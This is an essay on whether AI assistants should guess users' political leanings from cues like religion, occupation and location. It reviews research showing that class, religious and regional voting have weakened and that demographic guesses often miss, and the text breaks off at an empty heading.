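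An assistant also doesn't have to ask before it answers. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually attempt the task while saying what further information would help. Asked about colleges in Rochester, for example, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another. This works less well for party affiliation. "I've assumed you're a Republican" is honest, but many people would find it more offensive than a question. For political topics, a general answer followed by an offer to go further seems better.

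An assistant that offers political perspectives has to make the same offer to everyone. If it asks only churchgoers whether they would like a conservative perspective, it has already guessed their politics from their churchgoing.

### When the common answer is slanted

People who favour adaptation reply that an equal answer has its own slant, and they are right that neutrality requires choices. OpenAI's standard shows why, because a view's acceptance can differ from its evidential support. A tariff policy, for example, may be popular with voters but have few defenders among economists. Someone has to decide how much space to give it, and under a strict equal-answer rule that decision affects every user.

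One argument for the equal-answer view is that a slant is easier to find and correct when everyone receives it. Critics can examine one answer, and the company can fix it once. If the assistant slants its answers differently for each presumed identity, users may never see enough of them to notice. But until the company corrects the common answer, the people whom that answer serves worst have to know what is missing to ask for it.

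Hall's menu would help them, but it too sorts people into categories that may not fit them. A commenter on Hall's post asked where the app's perspectives, including "Libertarian" and "MAGA", came from, and suggested adding others such as "Old School Republican" and "Social Democrat". A pro-union Catholic who votes Republican might not recognise themselves in any of these. Hall suggests that companies could work with political groups to write the perspectives or let third parties supply them. The commenter also suggested letting people describe their politics in their own words, which seems to better fit a view that relies on what users say.

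### What users want

If most people wanted an assistant to match their politics, refusing would need a strong justification. The most direct evidence on what people want comes from research by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, which found that Democrats preferred more left-wing answers to politically charged questions and Republicans more right-wing ones, but both groups liked neutral answers most. Hall also cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their views, even though these chatbots left them less informed. Hall's explanation is that people enjoy agreement in the moment but favour neutrality on reflection. This is plausible, and if it is right, a company that tunes its assistant to immediate reactions will overestimate the demand for tailoring.

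These results support a neutral first answer, but they don't show what people think of an assistant that infers their party from their church. The few people who want help deciding how to vote can get it from an assistant that asks about their priorities. On the equal-answer view, the popularity of an approach isn't enough to justify it, since people also like flattery.

The positions for and against adapting depend on several questions of fact: how much class, religion and region reveal about a vote, whether models estimate this accurately or exaggerate it, how a presumed identity changes the facts and advice in an answer, and whether a model that has read the cues can avoid guessing. If guesses are poor or make answers less truthful, the case for using them is weak even by its own standards. If models can't avoid guessing, a rule against it can only govern how they use the guess. Other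 disagreements are about principle, and better data would not end them. They concern whether an accurate guess can wrong someone who chose not to state their politics, whether a user who names a party has given the assistant permission to change the substance of an answer, how much shared facts matter when a user would prefer something else, and who should decide what a fair common answer contains.

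## How well class, religion and region predict a vote

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, every month to see how they chose between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. In *The People's Choice* (1944), Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet reported that social and economic standing, religion, and living in town or in the country strongly predicted a person's vote. Better-off people, Protestants and country people leaned Republican, while poorer people, Catholics and townspeople leaned Democratic.

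By that rule, the Catholic electrician from small-town Ohio would probably have been a Democrat. Many people reading the same description today would guess Republican. A cue can weaken over time or come to predict the opposite party, so an assistant that relies on an old pattern may be confidently wrong.

Political scientists call voting along lasting social divisions such as class, religion or region cleavage voting. The decline they have documented is mainly in class and religious voting in Western Europe. (In the United States, demographics taken together have been modest and fairly stable predictors since 1952.)

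### Class and the Alford index

The American sociologist Robert Alford introduced the simplest measure of class voting, the Alford index, in the early 1960s. It is the percentage of manual workers who vote for the left minus the percentage of non-manual workers who do. If 60% of manual workers and 30% of non-manual workers vote left, the index is 30. It would be 100 if every manual worker voted left and no non-manual worker did, and 0 if the two classes voted left at the same rate.

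An index of 30 improves a guess about someone's vote less than one might expect. Suppose there are only two parties and the two classes are the same size. If guessing "right" for everyone is correct 55% of the time, guessing "left" for manual workers and "right" for everyone else will be correct 65% of the time, so knowing a person's class adds 10 points.

Sweden once had some of the strongest class voting in the world. The University of Gothenburg (2020) puts the country's class-voting index at 51 in 1956, 55 in 1960, 46 in 1964 and 38 in 1968. By 2018, about 47% of workers and 34% of the middle class voted for the Social Democrats or the Left Party, a gap of roughly 13 points. The 2018 survey used postal and web questionnaires instead of in-person interviews, so the comparison is not exact. Guessing that a Swedish worker voted left would have been right 73% of the time in 1956, but slightly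 less than half the time in 2018.

The index started lower in other countries and also fell. In election surveys, the British index was near 40 in the 1950s and 1960s and in the low twenties by the 1980s. Over the same period, it fell from the mid-thirties to the low teens in West Germany and from about 16 to about 8 in the United States. *Changing Party Systems, Socio-Economic Cleavages, and Nationalism in Northern Europe, 1956-2017* (Martínez-Toledano and Sodano, 2021) reports that strong class cleavages progressively declined in all five Nordic countries.

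### Fewer workers, or workers who vote less alike

Class can lose importance in elections because manual workers become a smaller part of the electorate, which political scientists call structural dealignment, or because they vote less differently from everyone else, which is behavioural dealignment. Only behavioural dealignment makes class a worse guide to how a known manual worker votes. If 60% of electricians vote left, guessing that an electrician votes left will be right 60% of the time, whether the country has a thousand electricians or a million.

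The Alford index ignores the size of the classes and lumps all parties into left and right. To get round both problems, Goldberg (2019), in *The evolution of cleavage voting in four Western countries*, uses the lambda index, which the political scientist Romain Lachat developed. It measures how far each group's votes depart from the average:

λ = √( Σ *w* × *v* × (*p* − *m*)² )

The sum covers every pairing of a social group with a party. For each pairing, *p* is the probability that a member of the group votes for the party, *m* is the average of that probability across all groups, *w* is the group's share of voters, and *v* is the party's share of the vote. Lambda is 0 when all groups vote alike, and it approaches its maximum of 0.5 when each group votes solidly for a party of its own.

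In the same invented country, 60% of manual and 30% of non-manual workers vote left, and each class is half the electorate. Overall, 45% vote left, each class is 15 points away from that average, and lambda is 0.15. If manual workers shrink to a fifth of the electorate and each class votes as before, lambda drops to 0.12, but the Alford index is still 30 and a guess about any manual worker's vote is as accurate as it was.

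Class now helps less in predicting votes across the whole electorate. Guessing by class is correct 68% of the time, but guessing that everyone votes for the right is correct 64% of the time, so class adds only 4 points instead of 10. An assistant that talks to everybody would gain less from knowing people's jobs, even though it would do no worse with the electrician.

Goldberg calculates lambda twice for each election to separate changes in group size from changes in how people vote. One calculation uses the groups' real sizes, and the other holds them at their average from the first two elections, so any fall in the latter must come from how people vote. The surveys cover 40 to 60 years in four countries. For religion, Goldberg sorts voters into active and inactive Catholics, active and inactive Protestants, and everyone else.

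| Country and years | Class | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1964–2015 | Fell almost steadily, mostly because voting changed; shrinking groups added to the fall in the last two elections | Already low in the 1960s, and flat since |
| Netherlands, 1971–2012 | Low and flat since the 1980s, when the class data begin | Fell clearly, mostly because voting changed, partly because groups shrank |
| Switzerland, 1971–2015 | Fell from 1975 because voting changed | Fell clearly until the 1990s and more slowly since, because voting changed |
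| United States, 1952–2012 | Rose and fell without a trend; recently higher than in the other three | Low in the 1950s, very high in 1960, and low again in recent elections |

Goldberg concludes that where cleavage voting fell, changes in how people voted account for almost all of the decline. Guesses about the votes of British manual workers, Swiss Catholics and Dutch churchgoers have therefore become less reliable. Guesses about British churchgoers have not become much worse, because church membership was a weak predictor in the surveys to begin with. The American spike in 1960 came when John F. Kennedy, a Catholic, was running for president, which suggests that a cue's predictive value can depend heavily on who the candidates are.

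These figures hold sex, age and education constant, so they measure what class adds among people who are alike in those respects. But when an assistant knows only someone's job, the job is also a clue to the person's education and sex. Goldberg repeated the class analysis without controlling for education and found the same broad trends.

Guessing that a badly paid manual worker voted Labour may also be wrong because the person did not vote. Studies of party choice leave out this kind of error. Goldberg's lambda, for example, covers only people who voted, and the gap in turnout between classes has grown in all four countries. In Britain in 2015, professionals were about twice as likely to vote as unskilled workers. johansen.se's *The true class divide in British politics* puts the British class gap in turnout at under 5 percentage points in 1964 and 16 in 2024. This gap is presumably smaller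 than Goldberg's because it compares broader classes than his two extremes.

### Is the decline overstated?

The political scientist Martin Elff argued in 2007 that others had overstated the decline of social cleavages in Western Europe, and that the decline varied by country. Goldberg's results support the second claim. Class voting clearly fell in two of the four countries and religious voting in two, but both fell only in Switzerland. A rule about Catholics learned from Dutch elections would not help predict votes in Britain.

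The first half is harder to defend for the countries that show a decline, because the decline is substantial. Goldberg replies that some trends look flat because the data begin too late. In the United States, class and religious voting had probably fallen before the first survey in 1952. A late start can also make a trend look like a decline. Without the elections of the 1950s, American religious voting would appear to decline clearly from a high point in 1960, although over the whole period it mostly goes up and down.

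*Class Is Not Dead* (2007) makes a more basic objection, that the Alford index measures the wrong thing. It argues that cultural voting, rooted in differences of education, grew after the Second World War, and that researchers mistook this for a decline in class voting. Non-manual workers tend to earn more than manual workers, which inclines them to the right on economic questions. They also tend to have more education, which increasingly inclines them to the left on cultural questions. The Alford index captures only the net result, so it falls when the cultural divide grows, even if people vote on their economic interests as much as they ever did. The paper reports that income had in fact come to matter more.

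Later and larger data support the part about education but not the part about income. *Brahmin Left versus Merchant Right* (Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty, 2021) combined surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies. In the 1960s, the richest tenth of voters were about 15 percentage points less likely than everyone else to vote left, after adjusting for education and other characteristics. By the late 2010s, the gap was about 10 points. Without the adjustments, the gap fell from nearly 20 points to about 5. These averages cover twelve countries and a longer period, so they don't quite refute the earlier finding, but they make it hard to say that income has been gaining influence.

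The objection matters less for guessing a person's vote than it does in political sociology. If an electrician's income and education pull in opposite directions, someone who knows only the occupation can use only the net effect. The hidden influence of class helps only a guesser who also knows the person's income or schooling.

In work on Finland, Tiihonen and Söderlund separate traditional class voting, in which manual workers vote for left parties, from total class voting, which covers differences between classes in their choice of any party. The first can fall without the second falling when workers leave the left for a nationalist party. If 30% of manual workers vote left, 20% for the mainstream right and 50% for nationalists, while non-manual workers split 30%, 60% and 10%, the Alford index is zero because the left's share is the same in both classes. Yet if the classes are equal in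 size, guessing by class is right 55% of the time, against 40% for guessing the most popular party for everyone. A researcher looking only at the index would wrongly conclude that class no longer predicts votes.

### Britain after the class divide

British elections offer the longest record. *The rise and fall of class voting in Britain, 1885–2024* (2026) matches the results of 37 general elections to census data on occupations, and compares the most working-class quarter of constituencies with the least. From 1923 until the early 1990s, Labour's vote share averaged 29 points higher in the working-class seats, and the gap rarely moved far from that. It was 31 points in 1992, about 24 between 2001 and 2010, 13 in 2019 and 12 in 2024, the smallest since 1910.

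The Conservatives kept their advantage in middle-class seats for longer. It averaged 22 points for nearly a century, then fell to 13 in 2017, the year after the Brexit referendum, and to 8 in 2019. In 2024 it was 9. In a statistical model used to find turning points, the decline starts in about 1991 for Labour and about 2014 for the Conservatives.

This history differs from the one in Goldberg's surveys, where British class voting declines from the 1960s onwards. The two don't necessarily conflict, because Goldberg studied voters while the 2026 paper studied places. A constituency's vote reflects both the people who live there and what they share as neighbours, such as the local party, the dominant employer and the union branch. Manual workers could have been drifting from Labour since the 1960s while working-class towns remained reliably Labour. The paper explicitly does not estimate how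 individuals behave. Guessing a user's politics from their address is therefore risky, since a town with a strong Labour vote may contain many electricians who vote for someone else.

The shrinking of the working class cannot explain the pattern in the constituencies either, because the comparison is always between the most and least working-class quarters of constituencies at the time. It measures how differently those places vote, whatever the size of the class overall. Manual workers fell from around 80% of the workforce in the nineteenth century to less than 40% in the twenty-first, and the share of constituencies where they were a majority fell from 92% in the 1960s to 3% by 2024.

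The researchers think the abrupt timing suggests that the parties were responsible, though they acknowledge that they did not test this directly. The gap began to close as Labour under Tony Blair moved towards the centre on economic questions, courted business and chose fewer working-class candidates. Slow social change over decades is a poor explanation for such a sudden shift. If the researchers are right, how well class predicts a vote depends partly on what parties offer, and a new party could make class a better predictor again.

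Reform UK, Nigel Farage's anti-immigration party, might be doing so. It won about 14% of the vote in 2024 and led most national polls in 2025. Humphrey Southall, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, notes that its rise in many working-class areas has made some people wonder whether it is the new party of the working class. Polls have found it much more popular with non-graduates than graduates. If manual workers settle on Reform, Britain could end up with weak traditional class voting but a good deal of total class voting, as in the invented example above.

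The 2024 election also shows that guesses about individual voters can become wrong even when the social pattern of voting is stable. *Fragmented and Dealigned* (2024) reports that the demographic predictors of the vote in each constituency were not radically different from those in earlier elections, even though Conservative support collapsed. Places that had been relatively Conservative mostly stayed so. But when a party loses nearly half its vote, many people in the groups that favored it most stop voting for it too. An assistant that had learned in 2019 that a certain kind of voter was "probably Conservative" could still have ranked the groups correctly in 2024 while misjudging most of the people in them.

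### Religion

Religion used to predict votes partly because religious voters had their own parties, some of which no longer exist. Dutch Catholics, Protestants and Calvinists once had separate parties, which merged into the Christian Democratic Appeal. The Swiss Christian Democrats, traditionally a Catholic party, opened up to Christians in general. Goldberg notes that this attracted few Protestants and drove away Catholic supporters. When parties stop representing a single church, a person's church becomes a weaker predictor of which party they support.

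A broader divide between religious and secular voters has lasted. In every Western democracy for which Gethin and colleagues have data, members of the majority religion are less likely to vote left than everyone else, as they were in the 1950s. The gap has narrowed, most quickly in Catholic and mixed Catholic-Protestant countries, where it used to be widest. Lonsdale (2024), in *Sociodemographic Inequalities and Political Cleavages*, added more recent elections from twelve Western countries to the same database and found no further change on average, although the gap changed a lot in Sweden and Finland, in opposite directions.

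How often Christians attend church may matter as much to their vote as which church they belong to, so Goldberg separates active members from inactive ones. A user who mentions going to Mass every Sunday has given more evidence of their politics than one who mentions a Catholic upbringing, though both are weak evidence in a country where religious voting has faded.

Religion predicts votes much better among Muslims in Western countries than among the Christian majority. Gethin and colleagues found that Muslim voters were far more likely than others to support left-wing parties, by more than 40 points in several countries. Lonsdale found that a sizeable gap remained in all seven countries with recent data. Gethin and colleagues link this gap to hostility from conservative and anti-immigration parties, and it is largest where anti-immigration movements are powerful. Religion has become a weaker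 cue in Western Europe mainly for the Christian majority, and it would be a mistake to assume the same of a minority that a major party campaigns against.

### Where people live

A user's region can determine which parties are on the ballot. The Scottish National Party, for example, stands in Glasgow but not in Leeds. Apart from regional parties, voting in Western Europe became more uniform across regions mostly before the 1920s. Daniele Caramani, in *The Nationalization of Politics* (2004), traced this change to parties beginning to compete across whole countries instead of in local strongholds. Regional differences have been fairly stable since then, so region has not recently collapsed as a predictor of votes the way class has in Britain.

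The difference between town and country has been just as persistent. According to Gethin and colleagues, rural voters in most Western democracies are 5 to 15 points more likely than urban ones to vote for conservative and affiliated parties, much as they were seventy years ago. The divide has changed less than the parties, with Green parties now drawing votes in cities and anti-immigration parties generally doing better in the countryside. Capital cities in several countries have been moving left. In the more recent elections that Lonsdale studied, the rural-urban gap mostly held steady or widened, and in New Zealand it widened by about 11 points after urban support for Labour surged in 2020.

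In the United States, how well location predicts a person's vote depends on their race. *The Geography of Racially Polarized Voting* (2024), by Kuriwaki, Ansolabehere and colleagues, estimates how each racial group votes in every congressional district. Black voters consistently chose Democrats across districts, while the votes of white and Hispanic people differed greatly by place. Nationwide differences between racial groups explained 60% of the variation, and geography explained 30%.

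For a Black user, then, knowing the home town adds little to a guess about politics. For a white or Hispanic user it can change the guess entirely, because white voters, for example, may mostly vote Democratic in one district and Republican in another. How much "small town in Ohio" helps predict the electrician's vote therefore depends on race, which the electrician has not mentioned. An assistant that assumes the electrician is white, because most small towns in Ohio are mostly white, is basing its guess about politics on a guess about race.

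### Education, age and gender

As class became a weaker predictor of votes, the link between education and voting reversed. Gethin and colleagues found that in the 1960s, in the twelve countries with data that far back, the most educated tenth of voters were 15 percentage points less likely than everyone else to vote left. The gap shrank by about 5 points a decade and reached zero in the 1990s. By the late 2010s, the most educated were 10 points more likely to vote left. High earners mostly continued to prefer the right. Gethin and colleagues therefore call these groups the "Brahmin left" and the "Merchant right", after the priestly and merchant castes of India.

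To find out why, they matched 459 parties to a database of election manifestos, in which researchers classify each statement by topic. They scored every party on economic questions, such as redistribution and free enterprise, and on sociocultural ones, such as immigration, the environment and law and order. In the 1960s a party's sociocultural position was almost unrelated to its voters' education. By the 2010s the correlation was about 0.46, with liberal parties drawing better-educated voters. The link between high incomes and free-market parties hardly changed. Portugal and Ireland, where the education gap has not clearly reversed, are the countries where parties differ least on sociocultural questions.

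This is only a correlation, and parties may have followed their voters as much as led them. But it fits the British evidence that the issues parties choose to fight over affect which cues are useful. It also explains why the same cue can mean different things at different ages. More educated voters still lean right if they were born before the Second World War, but lean left if they were born after the 1940s. A university degree is therefore evidence that a woman of 85 leans right, but that her granddaughter leans left.

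Lonsdale's update suggests that the education gap is still growing, or at least holding. The gap was wider than its 2010s average in nine of twelve Western countries, including Britain, where it was 5.4 points wider at the 2019 election. Some of the increases were very small. The largest, 11.5 points in Belgium, comes from a single survey of 1,341 people.

A 10-point gap is a major change in how democracies work, but it is a poor basis for guessing a person's vote. Suppose 60% of the most educated tenth vote left and everyone else is evenly split. Guessing "left" for everyone would be right 51% of the time. Someone who knew each person's education would also be right 51% of the time, because they would still guess "left" for the most educated and have a 50% chance of being right about anyone else. Knowing education would justify more confidence in the guesses about the most educated, but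 it would not make more guesses correct. The true gaps are probably somewhat larger, because surveys record education in broad categories and Gethin and colleagues' method of converting these into tenths understates the differences. Comparing graduates with people who left school early would also show a larger gap in many countries.

Age has become more informative only recently, and the trend differs by country. Up to 2020, Gethin and colleagues found no general increase in the gap between younger and older voters, although green parties did better among the young. In the later elections Lonsdale studied, the tendency of voters aged 25 and under to favour the left grew in eight of eleven countries, by 12.5 points in Britain and 11.9 in Austria. It fell by 13 points in Finland and 8.2 in Germany, where the young have been more likely than their elders to vote for anti-immigration parties.

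Like the education gap, the gender gap has reversed. Women in most Western countries used to vote more conservatively than men and now lean further left. The difference grew in ten of Lonsdale's twelve countries, even after adjusting for religion and church attendance. The biggest jump, 11.7 points, was in Finland in 2019. In Germany the gap grew by 5.4 points when Angela Merkel stepped down as the conservatives' leader, and Lonsdale suggests that her departure may explain part of the change. If so, a guess based on a user's sex could be out of date as soon as a party changes its leader.

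## How often a guess from demographics is right

Any single fact about the Ohio electrician is a weak guide to their vote, but an assistant can combine several. Political scientists can test how well this works in the United States because the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has asked people about their background and their vote at every presidential election since 1952.

### Combining the cues

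Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, used this survey to find out how often demographics reveal a person's vote. For each of the 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, they took the respondents who said they had voted for the Democrat or the Republican, trained a statistical model on 80% of them, and measured how often it correctly guessed the votes of the other 20%.

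The study used two kinds of model, logistic regression and random forests. Logistic regression gives each characteristic a weight and turns the total into a probability of voting Republican. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree uses a random part of the data and sorts voters by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 50 or have a degree. A forest can pick up combinations that a simple regression misses, for example that having a degree predicts a white voter's politics better than a Black voter's.

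Using age, gender, race, education and income, random forests classified 63.9% of votes correctly on average, and logistic regression 64.5%. When Kim and Zilinsky added religion, church attendance, region, urban or rural residence, working status, home ownership and marital status, accuracy rose only to 67.4% for the random forests and 66.8% for logistic regression. Most assistants will know less than this about most users. Since two quite different methods do about equally well, a more sophisticated one would probably not help much with the same cues.

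Kim and Zilinsky note that a coin flip is too easy a comparison because some elections were lopsided. Guessing that everyone voted for the popular-vote winner would have been right about 62% of the time in 1972, when Richard Nixon won in a landslide, and about 54% on average across the 18 elections. Compared with that average, the five basic cues improve accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the longer list improves it by about 13. In 2020, the best demographic model was wrong about 34% of voters.

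Accuracy also shows no significant trend over those seven decades, which is surprising because the parties have moved far apart and commentators often describe Americans as sorting themselves into political tribes. Kim and Zilinsky suggest, as one explanation, that changes cancelled out. Between 2012 and 2020, education came to divide voters more, but race seems to have divided them less.

One of Kim and Zilinsky's measures, AUC, did rise. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen Republican voter a higher probability of voting Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic voter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The upward trend amounts to about 0.13 over the whole period, so demographic models have become better at ranking voters even though they are no better at classifying each voter by party. Kim and Zilinsky put this in a footnote because researchers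 nearly always classify people by whether the probability is above 50%. It matters more for an assistant, which can use a probability without assigning the user to a party.

### What a stated party adds

Accuracy rises sharply when the model also includes which party people identify with. Before 1992, demographics and party together never classified more than 85% of votes correctly, but since 1996 the figure has generally been at least 90%. Adding people's opinions on political issues improves accuracy by only another half a percentage point on average.

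*Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (Hartig, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of validated voters, people who said they had voted and whose names appear in turnout records. Among those who called themselves Republicans, 95% voted for Donald Trump, and 95% of Democrats voted for Kamala Harris. An assistant that needs to know a user's politics would learn more from the answer to one direct question than from many demographic cues.

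### The people the accuracy figures leave out

Kim and Zilinsky's voting figures, like Goldberg's, leave out people who didn't vote. They also leave out third-party voters. Both omissions make guesses look more accurate than they would be for an assistant's users, who include both groups. In 2024, turnout among eligible adults was 64%, and about 2% of voters chose someone other than Trump or Harris. If an assistant picked Trump or Harris as each eligible adult's choice, and was right for 67.4% of those who voted for one of them, it would be right for only 42% of all eligible adults, since every guess about a nonvoter or third-party voter would be wrong.

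An assistant would guess right more often if it only had to infer which way people lean. When Pew asked people who didn't vote in 2024 whom they would have supported, 44% said Trump and 40% said Harris. Four years earlier, non-voters had favoured Joe Biden over Trump by 46% to 35%, so these preferences can shift too. Non-voters are also younger on average than voters and less likely to have been to college, so a rule that works for voters may not work as well for them.

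When Kim and Zilinsky added independents as a third category alongside Democrats and Republicans, their models' accuracy with the five basic cues also fell, from about 63% to 56%.

### Wide gaps and weak guesses

Even the large differences between groups reported in election coverage can add little to the accuracy of a guess about one person's vote. Education is among the most discussed divides in American politics. In 2024, Trump won voters without a four-year degree by 56% to 42%, while Harris won graduates by 57% to 41%, a 30-point difference in margin. Yet guessing "Trump" for every non-graduate and "Harris" for every graduate would have been right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing "Trump" for everyone.

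More than four in ten people in each group voted differently from their group's majority. A bigger survey makes researchers more certain that the groups' averages differ, but it doesn't change this share, so a statistically significant difference can still barely help predict an individual's vote.

The most informative cues also tend to apply to few people. Black voters heavily favored Democrats in 2024, but Pew's figures imply that they made up only about 9% of the electorate. White voters made up 71%, and 55% of them chose Trump, so knowing a user's race usually reveals little about their vote.

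Kim and Zilinsky add that surveys record a label but not how much it matters to the person. Someone who goes to Mass to please their mother and someone whose social life revolves around the parish may tick the same box. An assistant that learns from a passing remark that a user is Catholic has the same problem, though it may learn more if the user keeps talking.

### The strongest cues

Some demographic cues predict votes well. In 2024, 83% of Black voters chose Harris. *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026) reports that white evangelicals voted Republican by 82% to 16% in the November 2026 midterms. But an assistant that relied on these cues would still misjudge about one person in six, more than three times the error rate of guessing from the party a person names.

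The averages also hide differences within the groups. In 2024, 21% of Black men voted for Trump but only 10% of Black women did, so a guess of "Democrat" was wrong about twice as often for men.

A strong demographic cue can stay about equally reliable across elections. Pew found that 83% of white evangelical voters chose Trump in 2020 and 81% in 2024, close to the share who voted Republican in 2026. Black voters shifted more. Trump's share of their vote rose from 8% in 2020 to 15% in 2024, and then about nine in ten voted for Democratic House candidates in 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). "Democrat" was the best guess for a Black voter in all three elections, but it was less likely to be right in 2024.

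### How quickly a guess goes out of date

For many other groups, the best guess changed between 2020 and 2024. Catholics backed Biden by one point, then Trump by 12. Hispanic voters favoured Biden by 61% to 36%, but Harris by only 51% to 48%.

Much of this reversed two years later. Mesa compares votes for the House of Representatives in the 2024 exit poll with those in the AP Voter Poll of November 2026. Latino men went from favouring Republicans by 8 points to favouring Democrats by 19. Catholics had favoured Republicans by 21 points in 2024 but favoured Democrats by 50% to 49% in 2026. An assistant that guessed "Republican" for every Catholic would have been right about 60% of the time in 2024 and about half the time in 2026.

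An assistant could not have corrected its guesses by making them all slightly more Democratic, because some groups moved towards the Republicans. The Democratic lead fell from 16 points to 10 among Latino voters aged 65 and over, and from 50 points to 37 among Jewish voters.

The size of these swings is uncertain, partly because the 2024 and 2026 figures come from different surveys. SSRS (2026), the polling firm that runs the new Voter Poll, says the poll combines the methods of the old exit poll and AP VoteCast, a separate survey that the Associated Press used from 2018 to 2024. According to WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), the design calls for about 75,000 interviews by mail, phone, text and online panel in all 50 states, plus about 25,000 at polling places in 15 states, including Ohio. The 2024 and 2026 figures also describe different electorates, because fewer people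 vote in midterms.

Estimates of the Catholic vote can differ a lot between surveys. In 2024, Catholics favored Republicans for the House by 21 points in the exit poll, but favored Trump by only 12 in Pew's survey. Some Catholics may have split their ticket, but probably not enough to explain all of the difference. If Pew's figure is the better starting point, the swing to 2026 was about 13 points instead of 22. Even that smaller swing would turn a modest Republican lean into a nearly even split.

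Other data confirm that voters moved, but suggest that the differences between groups changed less. *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026* (Hopkins, 2026) uses *New York Times* estimates that combine surveys with precinct results and voter files. In these estimates, the Democratic share among white voters without degrees rose from 33% in the 2024 presidential election to 40% in 2026, and among white graduates from 52% to 57%. The gap between the two groups narrowed only from 19 points to 17. An assistant relying on the 2024 numbers would still have known which group was more Republican, but it would have underestimated Democratic support in both.

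A group's vote can also shift when few of its members switch candidates. Hartig and colleagues attribute Trump's gains among Hispanic and Black voters in 2024 mostly to differences in who turned out. Of everyone who voted for Trump in 2020, 85% did so again in 2024, 11% didn't vote, and 4% voted for someone else. Biden's 2020 voters were less likely to back Harris, but only 6% switched to Trump or another candidate, while 15% didn't vote.

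A user's statement about a past vote should therefore stay useful longer than a group average. In the 2026 poll, 91% of people who said they had backed Trump in 2024 voted for a Republican House candidate, and 7% for a Democrat. If the electrician says "I voted Republican in 2024", that is still a good guide two years later, even though the Catholic vote has shifted a lot. It isn't a perfect guide, and people who have turned against a candidate may be less willing to admit they voted for him.

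### Why forecasts from demographic trends fail

Forecasters have long hoped that group loyalties would be stable enough to predict elections years ahead. In 2002 John Judis and Ruy Teixeira argued in *The Emerging Democratic Majority* that the groups favouring the Democrats would keep growing. The reasoning treats a party's vote as a weighted sum:

*V* = Σ *n* × *p*

Here *n* is each group's share of the electorate and *p* is the share of that group voting for the party. The forecaster projects how each *n* will change and assumes each *p* stays the same.

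Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, modeled how demographic groups voted in one presidential election and used the model to forecast later ones, covering elections from 1952 to 2020. They gave the method an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew exactly who would vote in the later election. Even so, the typical error one election ahead was 22.1% larger than the error from predicting a 50–50 result every time, and forecasts further ahead did no better.

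The electorate's composition changes slowly, so a small shift in how one group votes can affect the result more than many years of demographic change. Suppose a group makes up 40% of voters and votes 60% Republican, while everyone else votes 45% Republican, giving Republicans 51% in total. If the group shrinks to 36% of voters, the Republican total falls to 50.4%. If the group instead stays the same size but its Republican vote slips from 60% to 57%, the total falls to 49.8%.

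Demographic groups' political loyalties change over time. Calvo and colleagues measured how closely the pattern of voting across groups in one election matched the pattern in later ones, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match. The correlation was 0.82 after one election and 0.72 after five. When they used more detailed demographics, including religion and occupation, the figures were 0.77 and 0.67. Using more cues improves guesses about the election the data come from, but those guesses go out of date faster.

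Parties can also respond to a demographic forecast by courting the voters who are expected to defeat them, which may help make the forecast wrong. After losing the 2012 presidential election, the Republican Party published a report that cited demographic projections and urged the party to win over minority voters, especially Latinos.

A poor forecast of a national result doesn't prove that guesses about individuals are poor. National elections are usually close, so it's hard to do better than 50–50, and an assistant could update its guesses after each election. The instability of group loyalties does matter for individual guesses, and it may be worse for opinions than for votes. Calvo and colleagues looked at 11 issues, including trade protection, and found that demographics were, if anything, less stably linked to people's positions than to their votes. (Some of the survey questions ask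 for opinions relative to current policy, so answers can change when the policy does.) The electrician asked about tariffs, so an assistant that tailored its answer would be guessing the electrician's opinion on trade, and a vote is only a proxy for that.

Calvo and colleagues also found that election maps make demographics look more informative than they are. They compared two imaginary electorates for 2020, one made up entirely of high-school graduates and the other entirely of college graduates. A model fitted to county results put the Republican share of the two-party vote 73 percentage points lower in the college-graduate electorate, while one fitted to individual voters put it 22 points lower. Like the comparison of British constituencies, the county model describes places, so its estimate of the effect of education includes everything else that is different about the places where graduates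 live. An assistant that learned about small-town Ohio mainly from maps and county results would be prone to the same mistake.

### Which cues describe the electrician?

The electrician has mentioned a church, a trade and a small town. An assistant might also consider that most electricians are men and that most learn the trade without a four-year degree. The table gives the margins for four groups the electrician might therefore belong to. R+12 means Republicans led by 12 percentage points, and D+2 means Democrats led by 2.

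| Group | President 2024, Hartig and colleagues | House 2024, exit poll | House 2026, Voter Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | R+12 | R+14 | D+2 |
| Catholics | R+12 | R+21 | D+1 |
| No four-year degree | R+14 | R+13 | R+2 |
| Rural voters | R+40 | Not comparable | R+16 |

The Voter Poll's question about where people live has changed, and its 2026 figure covers small towns as well as rural areas, so the 24-point difference between the rural figures doesn't show a swing of that size.

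In 2024, men, Catholics, people without a degree and people in small towns all leaned Republican. In 2026, men and Catholics lean very slightly Democratic, people without a degree lean very slightly Republican, and only living in a small town is a clear cue. Ohio is a less obvious cue than it was, since Democrats won a Republican-held Senate seat there in 2026.

Combining some of the cues changes the guess again. White men without degrees voted Republican by 28 points in 2026, so a guess of "Republican" would be right for about 64% of them. White Catholics did so by 13 points, so the same guess would be right for about 56%. The electrician could belong to all of these groups, so the assistant could judge the electrician to be a toss-up or a fairly likely Republican, depending on which label it picks.

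The narrowest group that fits usually gives the best guess, if the person belongs to it. But the electrician has not mentioned being white, male or without a degree. If the electrician is a Latino man, the figure for Latino men in 2026 is D+19, and the best guess may well be that he is a Democrat. Narrower groups also have fewer survey respondents. Even a survey of 80,000 people will include very few Catholic electricians from small towns in Ohio.

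### Multiplying the cues

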